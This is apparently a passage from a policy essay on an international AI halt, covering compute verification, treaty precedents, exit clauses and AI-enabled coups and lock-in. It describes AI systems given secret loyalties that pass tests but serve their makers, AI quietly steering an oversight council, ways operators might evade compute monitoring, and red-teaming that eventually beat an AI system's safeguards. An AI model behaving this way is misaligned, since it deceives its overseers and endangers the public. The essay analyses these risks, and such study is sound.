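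It is less clear that a ban on research would be enough. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with common hardware might be able to work on a new approach unnoticed. Even if the ban worked so well that the computation needed fell by a factor of only 1.2 each year, the limit would still shrink from 16 chips to one in about 15 years. At the same rate, if dangerous training takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, it would take about 53 years before a single chip was enough. So a ban on research could keep inspectors away from personal computers for a long time, but how long depends on how much computation dangerous training takes today and how fast that amount would fall under a ban, and nobody knows either number.

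### Watching what people ask AI to do

Monitoring might reach ordinary people sooner through the models they already use. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to do much of the work of building superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then, so that judgement may be out of date. If existing models can do serious AI research, a ban on such research would be hard to enforce without checking what people ask the models to do.

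AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, so the basic method for detecting forbidden research exists. But a system that searched everyone's conversations for such research and reported the results to governments would affect far more people than any power in the table above. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on the use of models would be more invasive than controls on training. Governments could reduce the intrusion by checking only customers who run many copies of a model at once, since a large research project would probably need to do that.

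### What earlier inspections involved

Officials already work permanently inside some private businesses. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors on site. Neither arrangement has led to a police state. The more useful precedents for a halt are international, and they varied widely in how intrusive they were.

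The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved nuclear material, according to Scher and colleagues. In 144 countries, inspectors can also look for undeclared material and interview site operators. This has hardly affected ordinary life, because only specialists handle nuclear fuel. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that AI is different, because billions of people will use it and it can travel on ordinary devices.

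Nuclear controls have been much more coercive towards governments. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. MIRI's draft would authorise similar attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. People living near the targets would be most at risk from this kind of enforcement.

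The great powers have accepted inspections of their own weapons programmes, but on limited terms. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could wait outside certain former missile factories and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left, but they could not go inside. Giving Chinese inspectors continuous access to American data centres, and American inspectors the same access to Chinese ones, would be a much larger step.

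The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI agreement would need, because it regulates an ordinary industry. Members declare certain facilities, and any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. The convention brought inspectors into private factories without leading to searches of ordinary homes. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how governments would use that power in a serious dispute.

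MIRI's draft copies the challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections per country each year. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The earlier draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It* required only a majority of a 15-member council. The newer rule protects the two countries from harassment, but it makes inspections least useful against the governments most able to build superintelligence.

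Secrecy rules for nuclear research are the best precedent for restricting what scientists may study and publish. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, and the courts never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

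American secrecy rules spread beyond nuclear physics. A 1951 law lets the government forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions, and officials have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Until 1996, export rules treated much encryption software as a weapon, which held back a technology that ordinary people now use every time they shop online. This supports the critics' fear that controls on knowledge expand. But the government relaxed the encryption rules once businesses and the public needed the technology, and the country remained a democracy throughout. An AI research ban would go further than nuclear secrecy, because governments kept studying nuclear weapons in secret, while MIRI wants the forbidden research to stop everywhere.

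The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international ownership or management of dangerous nuclear plants, would have created a much stronger authority than any of these. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which the plan drew, expressed doubt that inspectors could police such plants if each country ran its own. The plan would also have prevented the great powers from vetoing punishment for violations. The Soviet Union objected to this and to the inspections, and did not want the United States to keep its bombs while the system was set up. Because the plan never took effect, nobody knows whether such an authority would have kept to its task.

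### How well the safeguards would work

Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, control by several countries and transparency as protections against abuse. Under their draft agreement, for example, inspectors could not take data away from a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they could report only what was relevant to the agreement. But in an emergency the director could tighten limits for thirty days, including the list of restricted research, and the United States and China could then make such a change permanent without formally amending the agreement.

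The rules need some flexibility because AI changes quickly. A better rule might let officials adjust most technical limits but forbid them to inspect homes or personal computers unless every member's legislature approved a new treaty. Legislatures might still approve one out of fear, but they would have to do so openly.

The new draft provides for less multilateral control than the old one. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It* would have kept information about declared training runs inside the international agency unless it found a violation. The new version would pass everything the technical body learns to the United States and China. This might reassure the two rivals about each other, but it would give their intelligence services detailed information about AI work in every other member country.

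Technical checks could reduce how much inspectors need to see. An operator could keep a record of every job its chips perform, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the chip time not accounted for was too little for a banned training run. The records would have to be nearly complete. If the operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s could account for 99% of its computing, the missing 1% would equal the output of 100 chips, which could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 117 days.

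Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips limited this way could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to read anyone's code. Secure processors attached to the chips might eventually replace these visits by confirming that the chips had followed the rules without revealing what they were computing.

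Few of these tools were ready in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. One method uses power and network data to recognise AI training, and was right 95% of the time when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it. Even with cooperation, a data centre running 1,000 harmless jobs a day would set off about 50 false alarms a day if the same error rate applied to harmless work. Each might give inspectors a reason to look more closely at a customer's private work.

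Ansari cites an estimate that secure controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Scher and colleagues think governments could add them to existing chips in one or two years once development was complete. Other researchers are looking for methods that do not depend on new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to monitor the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world so that neither party has to trust a processor the other has made.

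A government that could switch off chips remotely would not need to send inspectors, but it could also use that power to threaten another country's economy. Ansari notes that a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, would hold most of this power. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown could help, but nobody has yet put a detailed version of such a rule into practice. Ansari thinks that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", so members would have to accept some intrusion or some uncertainty about cheating.

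Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore start with many inspectors inside data centres, and might become less intrusive as the tools improved. Governments can work on those tools before agreeing to any halt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks such as live video tours of data centres to confirm that exported chips are where their owners claim. The United States could use these checks to enforce its existing export rules, and negotiators would learn how much inspectors can find out remotely.

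## Whether a halt would end when its purpose was met

Most supporters of a halt call it temporary. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and the plan by Scher and colleagues ends with its safe introduction. But governments might keep a ban after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which would be permanent relinquishment. This differs from a ban that lasts because the danger does, although people living under a ban might not know which kind they had.

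### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Bostrom's timing model assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate. But people often give far more weight to what is about to happen, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. A steady discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this.

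In a common version of hyperbolic discounting, a consequence of size *A* that lies *D* years away counts for

*A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose that *k* is 1, that lifting the halt costs officials 10 units of fear and possible blame on the day, and that it brings a benefit of 25 units two years later. Five years ahead, the cost counts for 10/6, or 1.7, and the benefit for 25/8, or 3.1, so the officials set a date. When the day comes, the cost counts for the full 10 and the benefit for only 25/3, or 8.3, so they postpone. They can then sincerely set another date five years away and do the same again. With a steady discount rate, the passing of time would change both numbers in the same proportion, and the officials would keep to their plan.

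Bostrom points out that postponement can also continue even if nobody is inconsistent. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to wait a few decades. A minister aged 50 in 2030 might want to lift the halt in 2050, but by then another 50-year-old will be minister and may prefer 2070.

He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A global halt would deliberately remove that competition. It would also leave no country where people could see more advanced AI being used safely, just as Caplan's world dictatorship would have no freer neighbour for its officials to admire.

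Some people would also profit from the ban. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that somebody might spend money to keep an agreement in force even after safe development became possible. They would likely include the inspectorate's staff, companies whose old models would face no better competitors, and workers whose jobs the ban protected. AI companies would lobby to end the ban, and at first they would be powerful. But their influence would probably shrink as investors moved their money elsewhere and researchers retired, while the inspectorate would keep its budget. If superintelligence carried a stigma, few politicians would want to argue for lifting the ban.

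*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a "considerable chance" that society will impose an indefinite ban in practice. It divides past moratoriums on technologies into those that soon ended and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. The 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was also short. If the pattern holds, a halt that lasted twenty years and then ended as planned would be unusual. But these moratoriums covered particular kinds of research, and none was a treaty between rival powers.

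### Conditions for lifting the limits

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None states criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out how a single state may leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. This is understandable, because nobody expects a ban on biological weapons to become unnecessary. Supporters of a temporary halt on AI do expect it to become unnecessary, so its negotiators would find little in these treaties to copy.

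A treaty without an exit clause can still end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A state may also be able to withdraw after an unforeseen change that removes the basis on which it joined. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a halt by four standards, given here from most to least important. The first is accuracy: the condition should track whether the danger has passed, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and other people try to block it. The second is that it should preserve enough national sovereignty that states would rather stay in the regime than cheat. The third is that everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met, and the fourth is that similar conditions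 should have worked before.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
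| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These scores are one researcher's judgement, but they show why the problem is hard. Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, and it is difficult to measure. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded, but none got past its safeguards on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too soon.

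The condition about incidents could easily make a ban permanent. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, so a strict version would probably never be met. Anyone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an incident deliberately. A looser version would be easier to meet, but several years with few incidents from today's models would reveal little about the safety of more capable ones. If the halt could end only with a joint global project, any state whose participation was essential could also prolong it by staying out.

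Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. Members would accept limits on computing power immediately and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the members could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose the limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

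A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke gives the example of a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the members might fall behind before they could respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Such short notice would also give everyone else little time to react if a member used the clause to start a race. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

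### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits they propose. Alignment researchers would have a years-long record of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work. Governments would have strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project would develop AI with due caution. Leaders might add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. But they offer these conditions only as possibilities, and the draft's articles on duration and revision include none of them.

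The agreement would last indefinitely, and either the United States or China could veto any loosening. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, so it could not resume development by leaving.

The two proposals therefore have opposite defaults. Suppose that alignment has been solved and that the United States and China each have a 60% chance of agreeing to loosen the limits, independently of each other. The chance that both agree is 36%, so under MIRI's rule there is a 64% chance that limits the world no longer needs stay in place. If the danger remains and each country has the same independent 60% chance of supporting an extension, Finke's rule has a 64% chance of ending limits that are still needed.

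One failed vote would not make a halt permanent. Suppose the two countries voted again at each of MIRI's three-yearly reviews, both had to agree to lift the limits, and each had an independent 60% chance of doing so every time. The probability that the limits were still in place after five votes would be 0.64<sup>5</sup>, or about 11%. A permanent halt becomes likely only if the reasons for refusing persist from one vote to the next, as they would with hyperbolic discounting, stigma and entrenched interests.

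People who prefer slower, supervised development to a full halt complain that MIRI's draft has no plan for ending the halt, since safety researchers could not study more capable models. Defenders reply that the council could loosen the limits once developers produced credible evidence of safety, and that future officials will know better than today's drafters what evidence to ask for.

That is a good reason to leave the details open, as Finke also does, but it does not explain how researchers would make the necessary progress. The draft partly answers this by letting its technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, including training runs above the normal limit, although either superpower could veto them. Yudkowsky and Soares have another idea, which Bostrom describes as a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses who would help the world build superintelligence safely.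 Children born for this purpose would need about two decades to grow up, so a halt that depended on them would almost certainly be long.

### What became of earlier agreements

If international limits tended to become permanent, earlier treaties should show it. The table includes treaties from Finke's survey and the missile treaty that Scher and colleagues discuss.

| Agreement | Planned duration | What happened |
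|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | 25 years at first | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but Russia's president later admitted a violation |
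| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | Nobody has left |
| New START, on nuclear arsenals (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 more | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |

Four of these agreements directly limited major weapons that the great powers already had or wanted: warships, missile defences, medium-range missiles and long-range nuclear forces. None lasted more than about 32 years. The ABM Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States left it when it decided that missile defence mattered more. A halt would require the United States and China to give up something they may value even more, so on this record it seems more likely to collapse too early than to last too long.

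The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest example of a temporary agreement that became permanent. It began with a limit of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But the danger of nuclear war had not passed by then, so the treaty had not outlived its purpose. The treaty also lets its members use nuclear power and allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons, which gives the strongest states less reason to leave.

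The Montreal Protocol shows that the world can give up a civilian technology for decades. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including some once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers found substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Narrow AI might replace some of what a halt would forbid, but probably not all of it, so the pressure to leave a halt would be greater. The protocol is also poor evidence about whether the world would give up a technology permanently, because the old chemicals would still do harm if factories made them again.

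This is a small sample, and Finke chose most of the treaties for their similarity to an AI agreement. More importantly, none of them could stop a great power from leaving. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the other parties did not take away its missile technology, but MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give up its AI chips and would permit attacks if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out, such as giving the United States and China each a switch that could permanently disable the other's chips.

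Such measures would prevent a halt from ending the way most of the failed agreements did. If both countries had to approve the continued operation of all advanced chips, the more reluctant of the two would decide when the halt ended. The historical record is therefore reassuring about permanence only for agreements with weak enforcement.

Strong enforcement might also fail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether either country would do so. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own and much of its economy. After a change of leaders, a government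 less afraid of superintelligence might prefer to join the race. Supporters of Plan A have tested similar regimes in wargames and say the regimes often break down. Wargames are weak evidence, but no government has tried such a regime.

### The trouble with an expiry date

An expiry date is the simplest protection against a permanent ban, because the limits end unless governments renew them. But every developer would also know the date in advance and could prepare to resume the restricted work then.

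If a five-year halt began in January 2028 and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, there would be 32 times as many chips when the halt expired in January 2033. Companies that expected it to end would spend 2032 hiring researchers and preparing enormous training runs. Each government would see its rival's companies doing the same and might conclude that renewing the halt would only help whoever cheats. Finke warns that members might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The expiry date would also give lobbyists a deadline to organise around.

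Something similar happened with warships. While the Washington Naval Treaty was still in force, Japanese engineers were designing the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice the treaty's size limit. Japan began building it in 1937, the year after the treaty ended.

Forethought estimates that an AI race could be much faster if it followed a slowdown. Under Plan A, governments would hold back software progress from about 2030, but the total computing power of the world's chips would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the burst would be 25 times (5<sup>2</sup>) faster than without the plan, and a year's progress would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the burst would be about 600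 times (5<sup>4</sup>) faster, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

Nobody has observed such a burst, so these numbers are very uncertain. But the danger does not depend on the exact figures, and it applies to an expected end to the halt as well as a sudden collapse. Forethought would reduce the danger by restricting chips first and letting software improve slowly. That would leave less unused computing power for a race, though it thinks more capable software might be harder to make safe than larger models of a familiar kind.

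Members could also loosen the limits in steps, as Finke envisages. They might raise the training limit tenfold each year for three years, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and keep the inspectors in place throughout. Companies would have less reason to stockpile chips, because they could not use them all in one run on the first day. If a new danger emerged after the first increase, members could stop before the next.

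The members would still have to decide what happened when they disagreed about an increase. If it took effect automatically, it might proceed despite a serious warning, but if it needed everyone's consent, one country could block it forever. Governments that think extinction is a substantial risk have good reason to keep the limits by default, because they can correct an unnecessary year of delay but not a fatal launch. To make endless renewal less likely, they could require every member's legislature to vote publicly every few years on whether to keep the ban, with a published explanation of which dangers remained.

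## Whether tyranny is likelier with a regime or without one

The risk that an inspectorate could become a tyranny counts against a global regime only if tyranny is more likely with the regime than without it. If a regime had a 3% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship and unrestricted AI development had a 5% chance, anyone who rejected the regime for fear of dictatorship would be choosing the larger risk.

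Scher and colleagues think the present course is much more dangerous than a global regime. They expect a private company to build the first superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with minimal public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would prevent them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control superintelligence before anyone has it.

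This argument is aimed at people more optimistic about alignment than MIRI. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone can put the chance of a human using it to rule the world at no more than 10%. The claim also goes further than Barnett and Scher's judgement that a halt and today's light regulation carry the same risk of a bad lock-in. Neither MIRI report gives a probability.

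### How a few people could seize a government

Tom Davidson studied AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), he said that a dictator today has to rely on other people to carry out orders, and must share some power with them to prevent a revolt. If AI could do all the work of soldiers and officials, one person might rule without anyone's cooperation.

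Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Managers of such large undertakings have to persuade these people that the work is at least acceptable, but a group that relied on AI workers would not have to persuade anyone.

Hadshar describes several ways to gain control of military AI. A government might train the systems to obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. A developer might give them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but serve the company's chief executive when it matters. Such a system could pass the loyalty on to successors it helped build, and an army might eventually adopt one of them. A country or company with a large lead in hacking might take over many military systems at once. A small force could be enough,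 since a few battalions have sometimes seized power after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

Nobody is known to have carried out a coup this way, and mature democracies almost never have coups of any kind. Before such a coup could happen, armies would have to depend on AI that can act without human soldiers. Hadshar also points out that seizing one government would not by itself give anyone control of the world, since no government today makes all the important decisions.

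A group might also become too rich for anyone to restrain. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care about citizens whose labour it no longer needed. One country might also outgrow the rest of the world combined. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% of world output after about 24 years. Other countries would have most of that time to copy its technology or refuse to trade with it, so this route requires either much faster growth or a monopoly lasting decades. Hadshar calls the economic routes "quite speculative".

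*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American victory in a race to superintelligence might end liberal democracy, which is what advocates of racing often say a Chinese victory would do. An AI that could overpower any foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The race would make this more dangerous because developers would have to work quickly and in secret. The paper takes the assumption of a decisive military advantage from advocates of racing and does not defend it, so its argument is a good answer to them but does not show that a takeover is likely.

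### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come to rule the world without setting out to. AGI means AI that can do practically any task as well as a person. Somebody has to decide whom the AI will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board.

If recursive self-improvement then caused an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress, the project could have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project's board would decide what happened to the world, even if it chose to give that power away.

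If this is right, the world could end up with a regime even after rejecting a negotiated one. The winner of the race could enforce its own ban on rival projects, and nobody else would have had a say in the terms.

Whether a project could get so far ahead depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long that pace lasts and how much the project still needs from outsiders. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army, can watch it and can take it over. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment, until they received a copy of the AI.

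Outsiders would find it harder to restrain a project run by several governments than one run by a single government, because the members of a joint project might control the whole supply chain for chips. But if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. So a joint project might be more likely to become a world government and less likely to become a dictatorship.

Scher and colleagues worry about a handful of people at a company holding power, whereas Forethought expects the government of the company's country to step in, probably in haste. Power might then pass from a few executives to a few officials. That would be an improvement only if courts and legislatures could still overrule those officials.

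Forethought describes its analysis as closer to work in progress than its usual publications are. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and if AI progress stays gradual, the first project to build AGI will have rivals before it can dominate anyone.

### How AI could make a tyranny permanent

Tyrannies have so far been temporary. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

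For a tyranny to last, the ruler's goals would have to outlast the ruler. Written instructions leave gaps that successors can fill as they like. With AGI, a ruler could leave behind an artificial mind that had studied the ruler's wishes in detail and could judge what the ruler would have wanted in new situations.

Computers could preserve this mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting each one to match the majority. Suppose that each copy of a bit, the smallest unit of data, has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

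3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup>,

or about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would also keep copies in many different places.

The AI systems that replaced officials and soldiers would have to remain loyal as they learned about the world. The regime could restart them regularly from a tested version, or have a fresh copy of the original mind make important decisions. It could also let many copies vote, so that random changes in a few would not alter the result. An extremely cautious regime could stop philosophy and technological progress altogether, so that its AI never encountered an argument or a situation that might change its goals.

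The regime would also have to defeat its opponents. If it already had overwhelming economic and military power, it would have the resources to watch everyone closely enough to prevent them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Labor strikes would achieve nothing, because the regime would not need human workers.

Caplan thinks communist regimes changed mostly when a leader died, a problem AGI would remove. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators would have ruled only four years longer on average if nobody aged, so most evidently lose power for other reasons. If Sandberg is right, a tyrant would gain more from loyal machines than from a longer life, because human supporters can change sides.

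Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are confident that it could preserve information and defeat challengers, but less sure that its AI would keep the same goals. Somebody would have to solve alignment before building it. The same methods could serve good ends, such as protecting democracy or basic human rights.

### Whether a halt would prevent this

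A halt that worked would prevent everyone from building AGI, including the officials enforcing it. Scher and colleagues want the limits in place before AI can automate AI research. A dictator who came to power during the halt would still grow old and need soldiers willing to obey. The halt would therefore block the most plausible way to make a tyranny last forever.

The halt would do much less to prevent ordinary tyranny. Police could still use existing models to read private messages and look for dissidents. The exemption for narrow systems would also cover software that recognises faces in a crowd. Unless the treaty restricted such uses, surveillance tools could keep improving throughout the halt.

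Davidson thinks AI well short of superintelligence could speed up the decline of democracies and make military coups easier. Finnveden and colleagues add that extreme stability might be possible with AI that is much worse than people at some tasks. If they are right, a halt that began after AI reached that level would come too late to prevent a very durable dictatorship. But no government has yet run its army and police without people, so for now the danger from weaker AI is probably smaller than the danger from unrestricted AGI.

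A halt with an exemption for military work could be worse than no halt. Armies would have the best AI as well as the weapons, and their AI would keep improving while companies, courts, journalists and opposition parties had to use older models. Davidson suggests watching the gap between the best AI and what the public can use as one warning sign, and a military exemption would widen that gap every year.

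### Competition as a protection

Opponents of a regime can argue that rivalry between companies and states protects better against tyranny. Hadshar gives several reasons why power might remain widely spread. AI research might not speed up enough for one developer to get far ahead. If companies kept competing for customers, ordinary people would have capable AI too. Politicians, voters and the press would fight to keep the power they have. And a would-be dictator might hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn against them.

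Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of stable totalitarianism, argued that most countries would also work against the rise of a permanent totalitarian superpower because it would be bad for all of them. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, the researcher Althaus wrote that he might disagree with Clare on this point.

A regime would weaken some of these protections. MIRI's draft would keep large groups of AI chips in monitored facilities, so a government that turned against its citizens would know where all the powerful computers were. Similarly, Hadshar acknowledges that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

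Companies can also gain control of the body that oversees them. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar uses, the US government responds to competition from China by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. The leading company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Within six years, executives from the two biggest companies are powerful enough to take over the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions.

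Rivals can restrain each other only while they are roughly equal. Suppose that the United States kept its lead of about six months over China, and that research became ten times faster once AI could do it. The leading American developer would then make five years of progress at today's pace before its nearest Chinese rival had AI that could do research. Competition would produce a single winner. A halt would keep the leaders at a fixed limit while others caught up, which could preserve a balance of power better than a race would.

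Even if competition prevented a dictatorship, it might still lead to a terrible outcome. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Farming eventually spread to nearly everyone, although nobody had decided that it should.

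AI could start a similar process. Digital minds that worked harder or copied themselves faster might replace the rest, and their goals could gradually move away from anything people value. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

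*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the protections before it are missing. Someone who put each at 70% would get at least 34%. Assadi gives no figures of his own. He also warns that moving toward a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny, and thinks that coordination among states may be more promising. A halt would be coordination of this kind, though it would end only one sort of competition.

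### Comparing the routes

The table includes routes that a regime might open as well as those it might close.

| Route | Who would rule | Technology needed | What could stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses the first superintelligence to take power | Its chief executive or a few insiders | Superintelligence that obeys them, and a large lead | Its own government, close rivals or a halt | No example; companies already use some models that they have not released |
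| A coup with military AI | A head of state, a general or an AI developer | Armed forces that depend on AI | Tests for secret loyalties, AI that refuses illegal orders, or human soldiers | Coups still happen, but almost never in mature democracies, and no known coup has relied on AI |
| The first AGI project becomes a world government | The project's board or its member states | An intelligence explosion | Threats from other states, shared control or a halt | Theoretical argument only |
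| One country or company outgrows the world | Its government or owners | AI that replaces most workers, under a lasting monopoly | Rivals who copy the technology, or a halt | No country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns 1% |
| A regime's inspectorate becomes a tyranny | Its officials or a faction that captures them | Mass surveillance and an armed force, but not AGI | Rivalry between members, narrow powers or withdrawal | Federal governments have gained power over time; international inspectorates have not become governments |
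| A government represses its citizens during a halt | An existing government | Existing AI and better narrow systems | Elections, courts, foreign pressure or limits on police use | Many governments have been repressive without AI |
| Competition shapes the world | Nobody | AI that can copy and change itself | Strong coordination, a defensive advantage or a world government | The spread of farming |

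The two routes to tyranny that involve a regime or a halt have the best historical evidence, because they depend on existing institutions. But history also suggests that repressive governments eventually fall. The routes that require AGI or superintelligence have no precedent, but they best explain how a tyranny could last. So if powerful AI is close and people can control it, a halt that also applies to armies probably makes a permanent tyranny less likely, at least while the halt lasts. The comparison is less favourable to a halt if AI progress is slow, because rivals would then have time to restrain each other without one.

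### The available estimates

Estimates of these dangers measure different things. Davidson guessed in July 2025 that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Judging by political trends alone, he would have put the chance at around 2%. A coup in one country would fall far short of world tyranny, though. If one in ten such coups led to control of the world, the risk of world tyranny by this route would be about 1%.

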